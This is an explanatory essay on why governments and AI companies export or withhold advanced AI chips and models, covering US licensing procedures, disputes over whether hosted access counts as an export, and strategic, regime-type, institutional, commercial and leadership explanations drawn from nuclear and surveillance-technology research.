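# Why governments and AI companies export or withhold advanced AI

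## What can be exported, and who decides

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the chips and computing power needed to build and run them. Much of it comes from a few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and the leading models come from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Export, in the broad sense, is any transfer of these capabilities to foreigners, whether by selling them chips, renting them computing power, giving them an account on a hosted model or letting them download the model itself.

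An export control is a legal rule that forbids an export or requires a government licence for it. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) compares three such systems in the United States. The Treasury administers financial and trade sanctions, and the State Department licenses weapons exports. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods and technology that also have military, terrorist or police uses. AI falls mostly to BIS, which draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. Congress drafted the Act broadly, but Cremean found that up to 2025 BIS had used it mainly to control AI hardware and had controlled only a few niche kinds of AI software. Congress has grappled for decades with how to weigh security against the competitiveness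 of exporters, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021).

### The forms of transfer

AI chips are processors built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. BIS can stop a sale by refusing the licence, and the buyer's own government can stop it at customs. Once the chips arrive, the seller cannot take them back, but BIS keeps some legal control over them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under a November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the owner changes what they are used for. This control works only if the owner fears prosecution or the loss of later shipments. It is weakest against diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes controlled goods to a forbidden one, because the party that ends up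 with the chips never applied for a licence.

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them through remote computing, in which the customer uses chips in a data centre in another country and the data centre's operator keeps possession. Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The operator can end a rental at any time, but the customer keeps whatever it has already computed, which may include a finished model. BIS has no direct control over the customer, so it has to act through the operator or the operator's hardware suppliers.

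Hosted access gives the customer even less. The model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and the user sends in questions and receives answers. The customer never receives the model weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, without possession of the technology. Hosted access is also the easiest form of export to reverse. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. Anthropic withdrew both within hours, from Americans too, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. However, a customer who has already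 collected answers to a massive number of questions can still use them to train another model, a technique called distillation, after losing access.

A developer can also export a model's weights. It may install them in a foreign data centre for a single client, where a contract and physical security still offer some protection. Or it may publish them, which makes the model open-weight: anyone may download it, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge. The developer decides who receives the weights, subject to any licence requirement its government has imposed, but only until it publishes them. Reddie links the absence of export restrictions on open-weight models to this loss of control, since no government can contain copies that are already all over the world. The United States briefly had a control on the weights of advanced closed models, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule.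 The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal repeal followed in November 2026.

The last form of export involves no border crossing. When a company in California shows controlled source code to a French engineer on its staff, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to France. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists exceptions for US citizens, permanent residents, people with protected status, and fundamental research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. The employer controls who sees what, and BIS can demand a licence, but no one can take back what an engineer has learned. The rule matters a lot to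 AI companies because they employ many foreigners. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model but would restrict these employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the fault that worried the government.

### How a US licence is decided

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS, which reviews the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. *Part 750*, the licensing part of BIS's regulations, gives the bureau nine days from registration to take a first step. It can approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it, ask for more information, or refer it to other departments.

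The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though each can waive review of types of cases that do not interest it. Energy looks mainly for nuclear uses. Defense focuses on national security and regional stability. State considers both of those, along with missiles, terrorism, sanctions and human rights (under the heading of crime control). Because BIS controls advanced AI chips under its regional-stability rules, Defense and State have the most reason to read chip applications closely. Each department has thirty days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and must cite a legal basis if it recommends denial. If a department makes no recommendation in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

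When the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder:

- The chair of the Operating Committee, an interagency body, considers the recommendations and decides within fourteen days. The committee takes no vote. A department that objects has five days to appeal.
- The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority within eleven days. Only an official whom the Senate has confirmed, or someone properly acting in such a post, may bring the appeal. Five more days follow for the next one.
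- The Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, also decides by majority within eleven days. The head of the dissenting department has to make this appeal in writing.
- The President hears the last appeal, if a department head brings one within five days.

Together with the first nine days and the thirty days of review, these limits add up to ninety days, the period within which BIS must settle an application or send it to the President. The wait can be much longer because the ninety days exclude time when the applicant is answering questions or negotiating conditions, officials are checking the foreign buyer, or the United States is seeking assurances from the buyer's government.

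On paper, no department outside Commerce can veto a chip sale alone. It can keep objecting, though this takes up its senior officials' time, but to block the sale it needs the support of a majority or of the President. The applicant is in a weaker position than any department. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must give reasons and allow twenty days for a reply, and the company can appeal once the denial becomes final. Even after approving a licence, BIS may revoke it without notice.

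### Rules, letters and lists

All of that presupposes that the transfer needs a licence in the first place, and BIS has three ways of creating the requirement.

A published rule binds everyone who deals in the item. Most American agencies must propose a rule, collect comments and answer them before it takes effect, and companies can then challenge it under the general law on administrative procedure. Congress exempted export controls from most of this process. The exemption, reproduced in Civic Source's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, removes both the duty to consult beforehand and the ordinary route to judicial review. BIS can therefore issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect on publication, while comments are still coming in, as it did with the remote computing rule of November 2026. BIS issued that rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had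 written and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this remark as evidence of a split inside the government.

An is-informed letter is quicker and narrower. In it, BIS tells one company that a particular export now requires a licence. The requirement applies at once, the letter is confidential unless someone releases it, and competitors can still sell similar products. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic. The letters suit a government that wants to act quickly, but nobody outside the government has seen a standard for deciding why one company receives a letter and another does not.

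The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, which alerts all exporters at once. A committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who belongs on it. Under voting rules set by BIS, a majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry requires a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a foreign company listed, at least until another department appeals through the same process used for licences. The committee can also leave the list unchanged and have an is-informed letter sent instead.

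### The dispute over what counts as an export

These instruments apply only to exports, and it is unclear whether remote computing and hosted access count. Congress's definition, available on GovInfo, includes sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. In reply to an October 2008 enquiry, BIS (2009) said that providing cloud computing was not an export, since the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, and that the provider had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this answer to software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it, with the caveat that an export of technology might still occur.

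Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to AI models and argues against the government. A user of a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so the developer has released nothing. The strongest reply is that a rival may be able to copy much of a model's ability by questioning it, a process called distillation, so access may amount to a slow release. But engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that machines execute, and BIS still leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. Rozenshtein gives the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon could fit that definition, whatever the status of the model itself. This is consistent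 with the 2014 caveat, but it would justify controlling certain answers and is a poor basis for controlling all use of a model by every foreigner.

The history of the law also weakens the case for the broad reading. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use but has not become law. BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the power, as WilmerHale notes. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule on chips for Chinese companies already covered rentals, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 advice or with its lobbying for the bill. A court may never reject BIS's reading, however, because Congress left little room for judicial review and, according to Cremean, judges readily defer to export decisions.

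### Controls outside Washington

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use items. It applies to shipments abroad and, much like the American rule on deemed exports, to transfers from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreigners. A separate catalogue lists which technologies are banned from export and which need a licence. To export a technology that needs a licence, a company must get approval in principle from the commerce authorities before it begins substantive negotiations, and then the licence itself once it has a contract. In August 2020 the government added several AI techniques to the catalogue, including personalised content recommendation, which gave the government a say over any sale of a Chinese company whose value lay in its algorithm.

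Companies make many of these decisions before any government does. Developers of hosted models list the countries they will serve in their terms of service, and both OpenAI and Anthropic leave out China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies whose majority owners are from excluded countries, wherever those companies operate. Developers enforce these rules by checking payment details, telephone numbers and network addresses, and closing accounts that fail. They can do this without a licence, a hearing or proof that an export has taken place. Customers can evade the checks by disguising their location or buying through a reseller.

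Export policy can change within weeks or months under the same statute, even though many people can block an export. In April 2025 BIS informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within earlier limits. In July the same administration promised to grant licences for the same chip, but Chinese regulators soon discouraged their own companies from buying it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two weeks later it let a list of trusted organisations use the model, including their foreign employees.

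## Explanations from rivalry, regime type, institutions and profit

The American government reversed itself on exporting Nvidia's H20 without any change in the law, so knowing who can block an export is not enough to explain why anyone does. Researchers have faced the same problem with nuclear technology, surveillance systems and weapons research, and their work supports four main kinds of explanation. The strategic explanation is that governments export or withhold technology depending on how it would affect their power relative to rivals. The regime-type explanation is that the decision depends on whether the supplier and the buyer are democracies or autocracies. The institutional explanation is based on laws, licensing procedures and the number of bodies that can block a decision, and the commercial explanation is based on firms' revenue, market position and lobbying. In all four, presidents,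 chief executives and departments are more or less interchangeable.

### Nuclear suppliers and their rivals

The best-developed strategic theory concerns nuclear weapons. France gave Israel sensitive nuclear help from 1959 to 1965, and Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967. Scholars had written much more about why countries want nuclear weapons than about why anyone would supply them. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found no support for the usual guess, that suppliers do it for money, as a country as poor as North Korea might, when it tested that guess against a strategic explanation.

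In a talk with the same title, Kroenig (2010) argued that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts powerful states more than weak ones. He counts a state as powerful if it could invade the new nuclear state with ground troops. If Iran acquired a bomb, the United States could no longer invade it, or credibly threaten to, without risking nuclear retaliation. A crisis between Iran and its neighbours might draw in American forces because they are able to get there. The United States would also have to divert diplomats and intelligence officers to the problem, and its promises of military protection would lose value for any ally that acquired its own weapons. A state that could never have invaded Iran would suffer none of these losses, and might even gain if an Iranian bomb constrained a stronger rival.

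A state is more likely to provide nuclear help if it cannot project power over the recipient, because helping does not reduce its own military freedom. It is also more likely to help if it shares an enemy with the recipient, or if it does not depend on a superpower for its security. Superpowers oppose proliferation almost everywhere, and a client state that ignores them risks losing its protector.

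Kroenig's data cover 1951 to 2000. He counted only government-sponsored transfers that were critical for building a nuclear weapon, which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* divides into weapon designs, weapons-grade material and facilities for the nuclear fuel cycle. He used statistical models to identify which characteristics of suppliers and recipients were associated with assistance, and in his later book he compared the results with historical cases. The supplier's strategic position mattered most. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) reports that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to provide assistance, and that economic motives appeared to matter little.

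On this theory, a supplier's behaviour should change when its position does. Kroenig suggested that China's nuclear exports had declined partly because China was beginning to think about sending forces abroad, and so had more to lose from other countries' weapons. By contrast, he worried about North Korea because the Soviet collapse had left it with no powerful protector to offend.

Sensitive transfers are rare, however, so a few doubtful cases matter a lot. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy who reviewed Kroenig's book, found the French case convincing. France saw Egypt as a threat because of Egyptian actions in Algeria, an Israeli bomb would complicate Egypt's plans, and open archives show who made the decision and why. He was much less sure about Pakistan, where the network of the engineer A. Q. Khan supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. High officials seem to have permitted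 at least some of this, but the state was so divided that it is unclear whose strategy the sales served. Kroenig's model also treats each state as a single actor and judges economic need partly by national income, so it does not account for payments that were too small to matter to Pakistan but could have made an official rich.

Wellerstein also complained that Kroenig avoids such difficulties by calling his model "probabilistic" without explaining what that means in practice. The complaint has some force, because in the late 1950s the Soviet Union, a superpower, gave substantial help to China, a neighbour it could have invaded. One such case doesn't refute a probabilistic theory, but someone has to say in advance how many would.

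The theory fits AI even less well, because Kroenig counted transfers that states sponsored, whereas private companies own most AI chips and models. These companies find the customers and set the price, and the government mostly decides whether to stop them. A company collects the revenue from a sale but bears only a small part of any loss in national power, so the weak support for economic motives among nuclear suppliers is a poor guide to how a company like Nvidia will behave.

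Kroenig's conditions are also harder to apply to model weights because weights cost almost nothing to copy. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and a recipient cannot quickly produce a second one for an ally. But anyone who holds model weights can pass them to a state that the supplier meant to exclude. A developer that publishes its weights has not chosen a recipient at all, so the conditions do not apply. They suit chips better, because chips are scarce and someone has to ship each one.

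AI also probably does not protect a weak state the way a nuclear weapon does. Even a small nuclear arsenal may deter an invasion, but so far a data centre full of American chips will not, and it could widen the gap between strong and weak states if strong ones make better use of the same equipment. Civilian nuclear technology may be a closer parallel to AI, since it also has peaceful customers and military uses. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* presents statistical evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. It argues that suppliers provide this help anyway as an instrument of grand strategy, for instance to support allies and the enemies of their enemies.

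Enough of this logic still holds to predict that, if Washington acts strategically, it will let China buy only chips that add little to what China can make or get elsewhere. Licensing much better chips while the two governments still regard each other as their chief rival would be evidence against the strategic account.

### Democracies, autocracies and surveillance technology

Kroenig's argument works the same way for democracies and dictatorships. By contrast, a growing number of researchers on AI exports assume that authoritarian countries get their AI from China and democracies get theirs from the United States. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence for a link with regime type. It studies facial recognition and similar systems that governments can use to watch their populations.

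No customs category exists for AI, so Beraja and colleagues had to build their own record of the trade. They started with 1,300 references from a Carnegie Endowment report on surveillance, of which only 313 described an actual deal. They then searched company websites and news reports, added firms from a commercial database of 2,878 surveillance AI companies, and had people check the information that software extracted. The final dataset contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries exported to 136. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

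A simple count of deals could mislead, because China exports many products to many countries. The researchers therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, and adjusted for the size of economies and the distance between them. China sold most of these other technologies about equally to democracies and non-democracies, but relative to them, a Chinese surveillance AI deal was 22 percentage points more likely if the buyer was an autocracy or a weak democracy. The data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 42 points. The same calculation for American exports gave a result close to zero.

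Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when protests, violence and other unrest were one standard deviation higher. Imports did not rise before the unrest. Beraja and colleagues did not find this pattern in mature democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI or other Chinese technology. The estimates are barely distinguishable from chance, but they suggest that governments buy these systems when they feel threatened.

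Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They combined three data sets, from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank, and used a statistical model for outcomes that fall into several categories. The United States and China both exported to democracies and autocracies, but regime type helped to explain American exports and not Chinese ones. The United States sold to a smaller group of wealthy countries. Income per person and military spending were two of the strongest predictors of American exports, but they found no robust pattern for China.

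Much of this conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Beraja and colleagues found that the average mature democracy made 2.4 deals with American suppliers, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made 0.8. For Chinese suppliers, the figures were 1.6 and 2.2. Before any adjustment, American sales vary more with regime type, as Unver and Ertan report. But mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more advanced technology in general. Once Beraja and colleagues adjust for this, the American pattern fades and a Chinese one appears. The studies also cover different products, since Unver and Ertan look at AI more broadly.

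Unver and Ertan say that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China. But among the hundred largest economies, Beraja and colleagues count 83 that buy surveillance AI from China and 57 that buy it from the United States. Their count deserves more weight because they searched well beyond the existing lists and checked individual deals. It still relies heavily on company announcements, and American firms may prefer not to publicize sales to dictatorships. Leaving the United States out of the comparison made little difference to the results for China.

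Neither study can show why sellers sell, because a record of completed deals does not separate the seller's motives from the buyer's. If a Chinese company sold cameras to anyone who paid, and autocrats wanted them more than democrats did, most of its customers would be autocrats even if the company had no interest in how they govern. The effect of unrest fits this explanation well, since it concerns the buyer's needs. Learning about the seller's motives would require data on which customers it turned away, which ones got discounts and whether its government paid for the discounts. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot test whether Beijing subsidises exports to autocracies.

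There is some evidence about supply. Chinese companies that won contracts from police and other security agencies at home gained access to government data, developed more products and became more likely to export. An autocracy can therefore help its firms develop products that other autocracies want, even if it has no plan to spread its political system. American companies have sometimes refused customers. Among the 23 in the data, IBM ruled out some sales based on the buyer's regime type, Microsoft ruled out sales to police departments, and Google ruled out sales to all governments. The first of these policies dates from 2018. The Chinese tilt was smaller before then but already present, so American refusals probably did not cause it.

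Chips are a better test of the seller's preferences, because the American government has to decide who may have them. If regime type guides that decision, democracies should receive chips on easier terms than autocracies that are as rich and as close to Washington. The Gulf monarchies are the obvious case to check. If they obtain as many chips as comparable democracies, under conditions no stricter, the regime-type explanation fails this test.

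### Veto points and private expertise

Changing an export policy can take a government years or hours. The institutional account attributes this difference partly to veto points, the bodies whose consent a change requires. Existing policy lasts longer when there are more of these bodies and they disagree more. Delegation makes change easier. When a legislature gives an agency broad discretion, as Congress gave BIS, a few officials can reverse a policy without persuading anyone else.

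The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has discretion over American export licences, which made the H20 reversal possible but does not explain why officials wanted it. The Entity List is slower to change because removing a company requires a unanimous vote. If relations between Washington and Beijing improve, chip licensing should therefore loosen well before Chinese AI companies come off the list. If a president could get companies removed as quickly as he gets licences issued, the voting rule would matter much less than the institutional account implies.

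Kroenig's finding on the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the institutional explanation some statistical support, but countries with no wish to export nuclear technology may be more willing to sign the treaty. The same doubt applies to domestic law. Cremean traces how the American system for commercial exports evolved in response to national security concerns, so rivalry may have shaped the institutions as well as the decisions. Institutions have independent influence mainly when they outlast the circumstances that produced them, as when a company stays on a list after most departments have lost interest in it.

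Explanations based on committee votes also leave out the government's dependence on the companies it regulates. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state cannot maximise both the expertise of private firms and its control over them. If it leaves firms alone, they innovate faster, but they may neglect what the military needs, build things it does not want or let the technology reach a rival. Strict rules reduce those risks but slow down the people whose knowledge the state relies on.

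Two pressures determine how a government handles this trade-off. Rapid technological change makes private expertise more valuable and favours looser control, while strong competition with another power makes control more valuable. Johansen and Kruck derive four modes of control from combinations of these pressures and find all four in American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

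| Period | Competition with China | Technological change | Main mode of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | The state and private experts pool their capacities |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Moderate | Strong | Voluntary guidelines with little monitoring |
| Mid to late 2010s | Strong | Moderate | The state tries to build its own expertise |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

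They measure competition partly by military budgets. US military spending was about thirteen times China's in the 1990s, seven times in 2010 and 3.7 times in 2015. They measure technological change using patents, computing power and reports of breakthroughs. They also look for official documents in which policymakers cite these pressures as reasons for their actions.

No mode lasted, because each caused its own problems. During the period of light regulation, the Army relied on Boeing to manage a large programme of networked vehicles but lacked the skilled staff to supervise the work, and it eventually cancelled the programme. When the Defense Department then tried to build its own expertise, it struggled to compete with private employers for talent.

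The theory fits the history less well than it appears to in the table. Johansen and Kruck classify the late 2010s as a time of moderate technological change, largely because the number of AI patents levelled off and computing power kept growing at its earlier rate. Yet in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. If the period is instead classified as one of strong change, the theory predicts binding rules a few years too early. Johansen and Kruck also chose the United States as a typical case to demonstrate their theory, so its success there is not a severe test.

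Their theory is only partly institutional, since it makes rivalry one of the two driving forces. They even argue against the view that a state sticks to the kind of control it is used to. For export policy, the theory helps explain why a government might stop short of a complete ban when rivalry alone would justify one. A company such as Nvidia pays for its next generation of chips partly out of foreign sales. Strict controls keep the present generation from a rival but may weaken the supplier that the government needs for the next. Officials therefore have reason to be dissatisfied with both strict and loose controls, and may keep revising the rules.

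### Market share, lobbying and dependence

Companies can argue against export controls on commercial grounds alone. A supplier that loses a foreign market loses revenue, and a competitor gains both the customer and the money to improve its own product. The supplier knows what a control costs it, while the benefit, a somewhat lower risk to national security, is spread over the whole population and hard to measure. On this account, companies have a stronger incentive to lobby against a control than most citizens have to defend it, and governments that want jobs and economic growth are inclined to listen.

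Companies do not all want the same policy, though. A chip designer gains from selling to foreign AI laboratories. An American laboratory that competes with them gains if they cannot buy the chips, and it can support export controls on security grounds while also protecting its market. Owners of data centres may want chips to be plentiful wherever they build. An explanation based on the interests of "industry" in general therefore predicts very little unless it specifies which company stands to gain or lose, and what.

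Supporters of exports also claim that selling keeps other countries dependent. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls for American AI to become "the global default". The advocacy group expects this to bring manufacturing back, create jobs and reduce Chinese influence. It welcomes two Trump administration programmes for financing AI projects, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica, and asks for more incentives and security guarantees. This argument treats the national interest and the exporter's interest as nearly the same, which may be true, but exporters have a reason to want the government to believe it either way.

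The mechanism is plausible. Programmers write software for a particular family of chips and train colleagues to use it. Switching suppliers means rewriting code and accepting delays, so buyers tend to stay. Their purchases help fund the supplier's research, chipmakers in the buyer's country have fewer customers to learn from, and the supplier's government can threaten to cut off future deliveries. American officials later used a version of this argument to defend chip sales to China.

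How much leverage this creates depends on what the supplier can still cut off. It can cut off a hosted service entirely, but with chips it can stop only later deliveries, and once it has published a model's weights it can withhold nothing. The threat also weakens with use, because a buyer that has seen one cut-off has good reason to pay for a domestic alternative, even an inferior one. The buyer gets the computing power immediately, while the seller gets only a possible influence over the buyer's later behaviour, so the bargain looks best for the seller when the buyer has no prospect of making its own chips. The argument is weakest in China's case, because China has a large semiconductor industry and a government determined to support it.

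Dependence also makes the commercial and strategic accounts harder to tell apart. If refusing to sell protects American power, and selling protects it too by keeping the buyer dependent, then the strategic account fits every possible decision. Explaining a sale this way therefore needs evidence that the buyer became more dependent, for example that it slowed its own chip programme or that its engineers kept using American software.

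The quantitative evidence for commercial motives is thinner than Kroenig's evidence for strategic ones. Unver and Ertan find a link between income per person and American AI exports, as one would expect if companies were looking for customers who can pay. But rich countries are often American allies too, and the link with military spending fits a strategic explanation at least as well. For China, *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports* (Solomon 2023) describes data on projects worth nearly $4.5 billion in more than fifty countries over 18 years. That is about $250 million a year, a trivial part of China's export earnings but possibly a great deal for a few companies. Wellerstein's objection to Kroenig, that a sum too small to influence a state can still influence the people who make the sale, applies here too.

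Lobbying is harder still to assess. A company that asks for a licence and gets one may have persuaded the government, or it may have asked for something officials already intended to grant. A case is informative when the company's interest conflicts with the strategic or legal advice officials are receiving, and records show what they planned before the company spoke to them. Kroenig's argument about French strategy is strong because historians can read such records, but much of the record of recent AI decisions is still secret.

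The size of a company's losses is easier to observe. If commercial interests drive policy, the American government should relax a control that costs a major supplier large sales to foreign competitors when the supplier is openly asking for relief. If the government kept or tightened such a control while the losses grew, that would be strong evidence against the commercial account.

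## Explanations from leaders and organisational roles

Rivalry, regime type, institutions and profit can all explain an export decision without reference to who was president or who ran Nvidia. Journalists and former officials usually explain such decisions by describing the people involved, and they often treat two separate claims as one. The leadership account is that a particular person's beliefs, ties and style decide the outcome, so someone else in the same job would have decided differently. The organisational-role account is that people argue for what their office or department needs, so anyone in that job would have argued in much the same way.

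A Commerce Secretary who urges the President to allow more chip sales may have believed in free trade all his life, or he may be repeating what exporters always tell his department. If his own beliefs explain the advice, he would give the same advice as Secretary of Defense, and Commerce might change its position when he left. If his post explains it, he would change his mind on moving to the Pentagon, and his successor at Commerce would make the arguments he used to make.

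### Beliefs and experience

In *Leaders at War*, Saunders argues that American presidents intervene abroad differently because they disagree about what makes another country dangerous. Presidents who believe that threats come from the way a country is governed have a reason to rebuild its institutions, so if they send troops, they are more likely to attempt what Saunders calls a transformative intervention. Presidents who look only at how a country behaves towards its neighbours are more likely to settle the immediate conflict and leave the institutions alone. In *Transformative Choices*, she compares John F. Kennedy, who worried about South Vietnam's internal order, with Lyndon B. Johnson, who inherited the same war but saw it mainly as aggression from the North.

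Saunders looks for evidence of a president's beliefs in the years before he took office, because inferring them from the decisions they are supposed to explain would be circular. Black (2012), in a review of *Leaders at War*, notes that these beliefs do not always follow party lines. If they did, the apparent influence of a president might only be the influence of his party. The reviewers in a roundtable on the book held by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, were less convinced. Reiter thought the early years did little to explain why presidents came to expect different results from intervention. Schwartz, a historian, wanted more attention to the political circumstances at home and abroad.

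Applied to exports, the theory implies that a president who distrusts China because the Communist Party governs it would be reluctant to sell it advanced chips whatever Beijing did, while one who judges China by its conduct could offer the chips in return for a concession.

Other researchers start with a leader's life rather than his beliefs. In *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016) argue that military service, family and earlier occupations shape how much risk a leader will accept. Horowitz and Stam (2014) tested part of this argument in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, using more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. The three researchers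 extended the work in their book *Why Leaders Fight*. A review of the book in War on the Rocks, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, adds older age and coming to power in a coup to the risk factors, but likens the predictions to weather forecasts.

A leader's military service without combat has no obvious bearing on decisions about chip licences, though a career in business or intelligence might affect them. Any such link would be hard to establish because countries do not choose their leaders at random. The data on wars have the same problem. If people who expect a war prefer a former rebel as leader, the danger of war explains both the choice of leader and the fighting.

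Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason made a parallel argument about companies in 1984, now known as upper echelons theory. Executives face more information than anyone can absorb, so what they notice and how they interpret it depend on their experience and values. Hambrick and Mason therefore expected a company's strategy to reflect observable features of its top managers, such as age, education and career. On this view, a chief executive who rose through sales might see an export control as a lost market, while one who began as a safety researcher might welcome the delay. But boards also choose executives to suit their plans, and a board that has already decided to expand abroad will probably hire someone who has done it before.

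### Deaths in office as a natural experiment

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided the selection problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Voters tend to re-elect American presidents during booms, and coups are less common when the economy is growing, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader can confuse cause and effect. The timing of a fatal heart attack or air crash has little to do with the economy, so these deaths provide a natural experiment.

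Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since economic trouble might provoke an assassin, and some other deaths that lacked usable growth figures. For each of the remaining 57 deaths, they compared average growth in the five years before and after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth also fluctuates when no leader dies, so they squared each change in growth and divided it by the average squared change that ordinary fluctuations would produce. The ratio should average about 1 if leaders made no difference, but it averaged 1.31. From this they estimated that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Chance would produce a ratio that high about 6 percent of the time. In a second test, which ranked each change against other years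 in the same country, the figure was 2 percent. When they pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared. Growth did not rise or fall on average after a death, because some successors did better and others did worse.

Jones and Olken found that among 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual economic growth by 2.1 percentage points. They detected no effect among 22 democratic leaders. They also found a strong effect among nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but none among 15 whose countries had parties. They conclude that leaders matter where institutions are weak.

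The result for democracies is less conclusive than it sounds, because it rests on just twenty-two deaths and the method can detect a leader's influence only if the successor governs differently. A vice-president who takes over with the same party and cabinet may carry on much as before, so the test could find no effect even if presidents were powerful.

Jones and Olken also looked for changes in particular policies. Inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in trade or security policy, the two fields closest to export control. They had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths, and wars are rare, so they could easily have missed a real effect. *Leader Value Added*, a later study of growth under individual leaders, notes that general evidence that leaders matter reveals little about what any particular leader contributed.

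The finding about constraints is the most useful one for AI exports. An American president has to win elections, but Congress has given the executive broad discretion over export controls and left the courts little to review. If a leader's influence depends on how few people can stop him, a president's personal views could matter more for chip exports than for taxes. China's leader faces no competitive election, but he governs through a party, and Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders in autocracies with parties. Their study measured economic growth, so it is only a guide to where leaders might personally influence exports.

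### Departments and their routines

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) is the best-known work on how posts and organisations shape policy. It explains a single event, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison used three models:

- The rational actor model treats the government as one person, who lists the options, predicts their consequences and picks the best.
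- The organisational process model treats it as a collection of large organisations that act according to their routines.
- The governmental politics model treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests.

The organisational model is easiest to see in the advice Kennedy received about bombing the missiles. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) recounts that the Air Force had a plan for heavy bombing as part of an invasion, but none for a small strike. It therefore talked about some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known missile sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a small strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts found the following week that the missiles were not mobile, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

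Organisational habits may also shape export controls. An agency that has always controlled chips by setting a performance limit will probably propose a new limit when the old one fails, even if the problem is who uses the chips. Companies can then design products just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

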